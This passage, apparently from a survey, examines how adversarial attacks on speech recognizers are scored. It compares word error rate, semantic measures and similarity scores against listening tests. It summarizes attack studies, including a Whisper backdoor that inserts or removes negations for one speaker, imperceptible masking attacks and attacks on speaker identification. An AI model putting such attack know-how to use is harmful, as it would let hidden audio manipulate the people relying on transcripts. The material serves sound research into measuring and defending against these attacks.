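If any error counts as success, as in Wu and Rajan's study, attack A has a much higher success rate, but it could have achieved this by changing "a" to "the" ten times. A higher error-rate threshold excludes such trivial changes, but it also excludes an attack that changes one decisive word. Reporting the share of recordings above each of several thresholds avoids relying on a single one.

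Errors on clean speech can make a failed attack look successful. Wong and Shen built attacks on one version of Whisper and tested them on the other, where WER was 33.3% to 36.2%. WER was already 34.4% to 36.3% with no attack, and none of the transcripts came back empty, so the attacks had essentially failed. Without the clean WER for comparison, it would look as if they had damaged a third of the words. The clean WER is surprisingly high, perhaps because the comparison counted differences in capitals and punctuation as errors.

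Subtracting the clean WER corrects this but creates two other problems. An attack that silences a recognizer with a clean WER of 3% raises its WER by 97 points. If the clean WER is 35%, the same empty transcripts raise it by only 65 points, so the attack looks weaker on the less accurate recognizer. Subtraction also hides changes in which words are wrong. If a recognizer gets only the third word of a clean recording wrong, and under attack gets only the seventh wrong, the increase is zero.

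*SoundBreak* uses another correction for questions about videos, counting only the questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. Applying that rule to whole transcripts could discard a lot of data. Even for the accurate recognizer that Pizarro and colleagues tested, it would exclude about a quarter of the sentences.

### "Not" and "the"

WER gives every word the same weight. If a recognizer drops either "the" or "not" from "you should not pay the invoice before Friday", it makes one error in eight words, but dropping "not" reverses the advice. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty", which leaves most of the wording intact but changes the departure time.

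In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built an attack around such errors by retraining Whisper to add or remove a negation whenever one particular person spoke. The attack is a backdoor in the recognizer, not a perturbation of the recording, so any comparison with the original audio gives a perfect similarity score.

WER was of little use for measuring the attack's success. The test recordings had no official transcripts, so the researchers used the output of a larger Whisper model as the reference. Even before the attack, the WER between the two recognizers was 11%, which could easily hide one or two changed words per sentence. Krčo and colleagues therefore checked only the places where the attack should have made a change. The attack succeeded in 35% of the target speaker's usable clips, compared with 3.4% for the unmodified recognizer. This method can score only attacks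 with a known goal, because in an untargeted attack nobody knows in advance which words should change.

Even when two errors both matter, their effects can differ. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that WER is the same whether a recognizer turns "Patrick" into "Patricia" or "playing", though the paper treats "playing" as further from the original in grammar and meaning. An attacker who wants the error to go unnoticed may prefer "Patricia", because the sentence still makes sense.

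### What the alternatives lose

The table scores four possible transcripts of the sentence about the invoice. The character error rate (CER) here includes spaces. Match error rate (MER), one of the measures that *WER is Unaware* (2025) reviews for medical conversations, adds correctly transcribed words to the denominator. With C correct words,

MER = (S + D + I) / (S + D + I + C)

| Transcript | WER | CER | MER | Effect on meaning |
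|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" missing | 12.5% | 9% | 12.5% | none |
| "not" missing | 12.5% | 9% | 12.5% | reversed |
| Empty | 100% | 100% | 100% | lost |
| Correct sentence three times | 200% | 205% | 67% | none |

Character error rate (CER) can separate many errors that have the same word error rate (WER), but "not" and "the" have the same number of letters, so these two errors get the same CER. CER can also make a serious error look smaller. In Lu and colleagues' example, changing "fifteen" to "fifty" gives a WER of 33% but a CER of 18%.

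Match error rate (MER) never exceeds 100%, but it is 100% for any transcript without a correct word, whether the transcript has no words or 300. It would therefore hide much of the difference between silencing a recognizer and making it repeat itself.

Another option is to count errors only in the words that matter for a particular use. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) calculates a separate error rate for sums of money, since errors there cost money in a negotiation. *Beyond WER* reports the share of medical conversations in which at least one relevant negation is wrong, such as "no fever" transcribed as "fever". Both scores are easy to interpret, but they would miss an attack that ruins everything except the chosen words. The negation score also counts a conversation with one reversed negation the same as a conversation with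 ten.

Scores based on meaning don't need a list of important words. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) measures the semantic similarity between the reference and the transcript. When "it is lovely" becomes "it is not", WER is 0.33 but the semantic error is 0.67. For fillers and paraphrases, the semantic error is lower than WER. *SMART* (2026) tries to identify the individual errors that change the meaning, so that a harmless filler doesn't obscure a missing negation in the same sentence.

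*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each transcript keeps the intended meaning, and reports the share that don't. It uses three rounds of voting to make the answers more stable. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't measure the amount of damage, so one wrong name counts as much as an empty transcript. Lu and colleagues add that scores from language models can vary with the wording of the instructions and between runs, and that repeated queries are expensive.

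Their own measure, SITAR, is a small model trained on examples that language models helped prepare. It always gives the same pair of texts the same score, which depends mainly on the worst error. An error that clearly changes the outcome of what was said, such as a decision, scores at least 2, and further errors can't raise the total above about 2.33. That suits a user who wants to know whether a transcript is safe to act on. But in a comparison of attacks, a quiet attack that removes one "not" would score almost the same as a loud one that ruins every sentence.

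## Do similarity scores agree with listeners?

The largest direct test of similarity scores against human hearing used music rather than speech. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers compare 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. None of the existing scores they tested closely matched the volunteers' judgments.

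In one task, volunteers rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In the other, they heard an original and two altered versions, and chose the one that sounded closer to the original. Each of the 3,000 originals had six altered versions, which form 15 pairs, so the second task required 45,000 choices. A version's score was the number of times volunteers chose it, from 0 to 5.

The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the clips in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A more familiar figure is how often two measures agree on which of two random clips is closer to its original. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of ρ means that they agree on this share of pairs:

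1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π

| Score | Rank correlation with forced choices | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 | 59% |
| PEMO-Q, a model of hearing | 0.31 | 60% |
| Best existing measure, based on a music network | 0.44 | 65% |
| Model trained for the task | 0.65 | 73% |

A coin toss would get 50%, so SNR is only slightly better than chance here. Its correlation with the ratings from 1 to 5 was just 0.18.

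The test may make SNR look worse than it would for attacks on speech. Three of the six alterations added random noise, one compressed the range of loudness, and two changed pitch or speed. Nobody had optimized them to fool a particular system. SNR is especially unreliable for changes of speed because they put the original and altered waveforms out of step.

The forced-choice scores also limit how closely a similarity measure can agree with them. The six versions of a clip always share 15 wins, whether all six sound nearly perfect or all six sound terrible, so a measure that correctly rates the first set above the second agrees less with the scores. The trained model's 0.65 may instead overstate its agreement with listeners, because the model learned from the same six kinds of alteration and might do worse on others.

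### Scores that work only within one kind of alteration

Duan and colleagues ran a smaller test on speech before they settled on their ratio score. Thirty volunteers rated how similar 90 altered clips were to the originals. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with those ratings. The sign is reversed for perturbation size, so a higher value always means better agreement.

| Alteration | SNR | Perturbation size | NISQA |
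|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Environmental sounds | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Changed pitch or rhythm | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All 90 clips | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

NISQA ranks noisy clips almost as listeners do and does fairly well on environmental sounds, but its correlation with listeners' ratings over all 90 clips is close to zero. This can happen when a score ranks clips correctly within each kind of alteration but misjudges one kind relative to another. For example, a pitch-shifted voice can still sound clean, so NISQA, which doesn't use the original recording, may rate it highly. The volunteers judged whether the speakers sounded alike, so they would have rated it lower.

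Duan and colleagues got 0.92 over all clips with a score they trained on their own speech samples, so it may not do as well on other recordings.

PESQ compares a recording with the original, but it can misjudge recordings that have been altered in different ways. *Audio Similarity is Unreliable as a Proxy for Audio Quality* (Manocha, Jin and Finkelstein, 2022) describes one recording with added white noise and another with compression artifacts. Listeners found the noisy one closer to the original, but PESQ scored it lower, at 2.57 compared with 3.31 for the compressed one.

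An error of this size could change a Pareto front. In Wu and Rajan's results for DeepSpeech, DE-Important, which deletes sounds, is on the front only because its PESQ is 0.36 higher than that of OP-Important, which makes sounds louder. If PESQ's bias toward deletion over added sound were more than 0.36, OP-Important would actually be better on both measures, and DE-Important would not be on the front. In the white noise example, the bias was at least 0.74. That example is a single pair of clips, and compression artifacts differ from deleted sounds, so it casts doubt on the order of the two attacks but doesn't show that the order is wrong.

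PESQ can also change when listeners hear almost no difference. Manocha and colleagues processed the same speech in two ways that differed mainly in phase. The PESQ scores were 2.32 and 3.16, while listeners rated the two versions 4.14 and 4.19 out of 5. Adding the same noise to the original and the test recording raised PESQ by up to 0.2. An attack could therefore score slightly higher on a volunteer's noisy recording than on a clean audiobook.

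They recommend no-reference predictors as an alternative. When they compared two speech enhancers, one scored much higher on PESQ, at 3.13 against 2.16, but listeners slightly preferred the other. DNSMOS and NISQA matched the listeners' preference. These listeners rated quality, whereas Duan and colleagues' volunteers rated similarity, which helps explain why NISQA did well in this study and badly in Duan's.

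### Tests on optimized attacks

Optimized attacks are a harder case for SNR than random noise because they can use masking. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, asked 25 people to judge four versions of a targeted attack. Two used masking, and two were built to survive room echoes.

| Version | SNR | Listeners' average rank (1 is best) | WER in simulated rooms |
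|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7 dB | 2.58 | 100% |
| Built for rooms | 15.6 dB | 3.68 | 37% |
| Masking | 7.1 dB | 1.18 | 100% |
| Masking, built for rooms | 3.6 dB | 2.56 | 26% |

The masking attack had about 37 times as much relative noise power as the ordinary attack, but listeners ranked the masking attack far higher. Across the four versions, the rank correlation between SNR and the listeners' order is −0.6. Four points are too few for a reliable correlation, but SNR clearly ranks the masking and ordinary attacks in the wrong order, and that is the most important comparison.

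The front changes too. WER here is against the chosen text, so lower is better. With SNR as the similarity score, the front consists of every version except masking alone, which the ordinary attack dominates. With the listeners' ranks, it consists of the two masking versions, and both of the others drop out. The best-sounding attack is thus the only one that SNR would exclude. (The WERs come from simulations. In a real office, no version ever produced the complete target sentence.)

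*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) paired each optimized perturbation with white noise of the same energy, so both versions had the same SNR. Twenty listeners consistently rated the optimized version better, especially at higher noise levels. Attacks with the same SNR can therefore differ in sound quality.

SNR is more useful when the differences are very large. Eisenhofer and colleagues designed their defense, DOMPTEUR, to force attackers to make changes that people can hear, not to stop every attack, so they needed a listening test to judge whether it works. The 355 participants rated six versions of each recording from 0 to 100: the hidden original, a deliberately bad version, an attack on the ordinary recognizer, and attacks on the defended recognizer with the defense set to three different strengths.

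The participants could easily tell the attacks on the defended recognizer from the original and from the attack on the ordinary recognizer. The version they heard accounted for 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, and the researchers report that the ratings correlated with segmental SNR. But under the strongest defense tested, only 2 of 50 attacks on speech succeeded, and the defense pushed their segmental SNR down to about −16 dB. Agreement over such a wide range does not show that the score would also match listeners' ratings of two attacks a few decibels apart.

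Segmental SNR also depends on the original audio. Successful attacks against the same defense averaged 1.9 dB on music and −12.3 dB on birdsong. According to Eisenhofer and colleagues, the two sounded similarly distorted, and the music scored higher because its loudness varies more.

The most encouraging result for PESQ comes from *Attacking UTMOS*, the closest recent study to a direct test on optimized speech. Its 14 listeners rated 80 clips, some untouched and others altered with random noise, a vocoder or a neural codec. PESQ scores had a linear correlation of 0.90 with the ratings of individual clips and 0.96 with the average ratings of the eight groups of clips.

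The correlation is high partly because the clips ranged from untouched to badly damaged. Suppose PESQ equals the listeners' rating plus an independent error. A correlation of 0.90 then means that the error's standard deviation is 0.48 times that of the ratings. If the ratings varied only 30% as much and the error stayed the same, the correlation would be

0.30 / √(0.30² + 0.48²) ≈ 0.53

PESQ could therefore be good at identifying ruined recordings but poor at ranking attacks that all sound acceptable. The listeners also rated quality rather than similarity.

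The same study also found that an attack could severely degrade audio without changing its UTMOS score. If an attacker's search optimizes a quality score, that score is no longer evidence of how the result sounds, and the comparison requires a different measure or human listeners.

### What listeners are asked

Listening tests also give conflicting results because researchers ask listeners different questions. They may ask whether two clips are identical, whether one clip sounds clean, whether it could be an ordinary recording, or what the words are.

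In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin and colleagues played pairs of clips and asked whether they were identical. Listeners said yes for 76% of pairs in which one clip carried the masking attack. They said yes for only 85% of pairs that really were identical, so some of the reported differences were imaginary. The pairs of identical clips make it possible to correct for this. If listeners call a share C of truly identical pairs identical and a share I of altered pairs identical, then

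share who heard a real difference = 1 − I/C

which is about 11% for the masking attack.

Another question tells listeners that one clip is altered and asks which is the original. Half of all guesses are right by luck, so if a share P of answers is correct,

share who knew which was the original = 2P − 1

Both formulas assume that listeners who hear no difference answer as they would for identical clips or guess at random. Ettenhofer and colleagues asked the same two questions, and their listeners judged 90% of the truly identical pairs to be identical. The ordinary attack in both studies is based on Carlini and Wagner's.

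| Study and attack | Called identical | Heard a difference (estimate) | Picked the original | Knew which (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin, masking | 76% | 11% | 66% | 32% |
| Qin, ordinary | 24% | 72% | 82% | 64% |
| Ettenhofer, masking | 44% | 51% | 80% | 60% |
| Ettenhofer, ordinary | 0% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

For the masking attacks, making listeners choose which clip is the original reveals more than asking whether the clips are identical, probably because people who are unsure tend to say "identical" but still choose better than chance. For the ordinary attacks, more people hear a difference than can identify the original. If Ettenhofer and colleagues had only asked listeners to pick the original, the two attacks would have looked equally noticeable. Their figures come from two clips per attack, so the exact values matter less than the pattern.

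Listeners' answers can also depend on the other clips in the test. Qin and colleagues repeated their tests with attacks built to survive playback in a simulated room. These attacks were much easier to hear. Listeners reported noise in 100% of the attacked clips, and in 83% when the attack also used masking. They reported noise in only 6% of clean clips, down from 19% in the earlier test. The researchers think the clean clips sounded cleaner next to obviously noisy ones. Percentages from separate listening tests are therefore hard to compare, even if the question is the same.

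Adding masking made the attack for rooms quieter but less accurate, raising its WER against the target from 14.5% to 23.0% in simulated rooms. The masking attack from the first test, which listeners could hardly tell from clean speech, never succeeded in those rooms.

People can understand a clip even if they notice that something is wrong with it. All of Ettenhofer and colleagues' participants transcribed the speech correctly, whichever version they heard. *GhostWord* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack triggered by a small change to one word, tested both whether listeners noticed the change and whether they understood the word, using the same 50 clips. Its 20 listeners tried to pick the altered word from three candidates, with "None" as a fourth option. They found it in 42.4% of trials, but once they knew where it was, they called the word clear or understandable in more than 94.7%.

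*GhostWord* describes 42.4% as only modestly above guessing. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, and over 1,000 trials a 17-point gap is far too large to be chance. Listeners who heard nothing odd also had good reason to answer "None" rather than guess. Depending on how many did so, listeners actually located the word in 23% to 42% of trials.

Listeners can also hear an attack without understanding its words. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) mixed speech into videos to make an AI model answer questions about them wrongly. Sixteen people reported whether they noticed the added voice and whether they understood it.

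| Volume of added speech | Noticed | All words understood | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

The model gave the attacker's answer in 18.3% of cases even with the speech muted, so the gains over that baseline are 3.6, 14.0 and 36.4 points. An attacker who only needs the words to stay unclear could use a volume of 0.25, but one who needs most people to notice nothing would have to use 0.05 and would get about a quarter of the gain.

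Computed scores differ in the same way. The altered recordings in *TransferBreaker* have a steady hiss and a PESQ of 3.0, but their STOI is 0.97, on a scale where 1 means perfectly intelligible speech.

### When nobody has the original

Most people who hear an altered recording have never heard the original. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker therefore doesn't need to match the original. They studied systems that identify speakers, such as those a bank might use to check who is calling. Calls often have some noise on the line, so the altered audio only has to be plausible, meaning that a trained listener would accept it as a genuine call. They add that nobody can prove a change is inaudible, since that would require testing every kind of listener, headphone and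 volume.

After training on six examples, participants in a test of plausibility labeled 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. The results include only the 119 people who passed attention checks. They labeled 93.7% of clips from Devil's Whisper, an attack that hides commands in songs, as abnormal. Such a clip may closely resemble the original song and still be implausible, because a song is out of place on a call to a bank.

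Listeners also labeled genuine but noisy recordings "abnormal" 46.2% of the time. A similarity test would have rejected one attack with clearly audible distortion, yet listeners labeled it "normal" five percentage points more often than the genuine noisy recordings.

Similarity matters little in some other cases too. Muting Whisper puts a new sound before the speech, so a listener would judge whether that sound belongs there, not whether it resembles another sound. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which also puts its attack before the speech, tested this by mixing its sounds with real alarms, traffic and door knocks and telling 20 participants that all the sounds were ordinary recordings. Abdullah and colleagues designed the Kenansville attack for dissidents, who need the person on the other end of a call to understand them, even if the call sounds poor.

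Zhang and colleagues go further and aim only to keep the recording usable, without trying to hide the noise. They cite earlier research that listeners accept noise if they rate quality above 3 out of 5. Their attack averages 3.01. They argue that noticing the noise may not help the defender, who might be unable to remove it or to replace the recording, for example if it is legal evidence. If software transcribes thousands of calls that nobody plays back, even loud noise may go unnoticed.

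These are good reasons to relax the similarity requirement, but not to drop all limits on the audio. If nobody will listen, a targeted attacker can play the desired sentence, which needs no adversarial attack. An untargeted attacker could send noise, but the resulting WER would be meaningless because the reference text would contain words that are no longer in the audio. WER measures a recognizer's mistakes only if a person could still have transcribed the speech correctly, so an untargeted attack has to keep the words intelligible even when it is free to change how the audio sounds.

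Even if nobody listens to a recording at first, someone may listen later. Travers and colleagues' own example includes bank staff who replay a call after a customer reports suspicious activity. Requiring similarity is cautious in such cases, because a recording that people can't tell from a plausible original is also plausible. But it makes some usable attacks look like failures. A study of plausibility or intelligibility avoids this problem, but it has to apply the same test to every attack it compares. Its result also holds only for the setting it tested, since a noise that sounds normal on a phone line may be suspicious in a studio recording.

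Even an attack that people can't hear may be easy for software to detect or remove. Travers and colleagues used Taori and colleagues' method, which hides noise above 7 kHz, to attack a speaker identification system, and its accuracy fell to 31.3%. A filter that removed everything above 7 kHz brought accuracy back to 79.3%, and one with a 6.5 kHz cutoff kept it above 90%.
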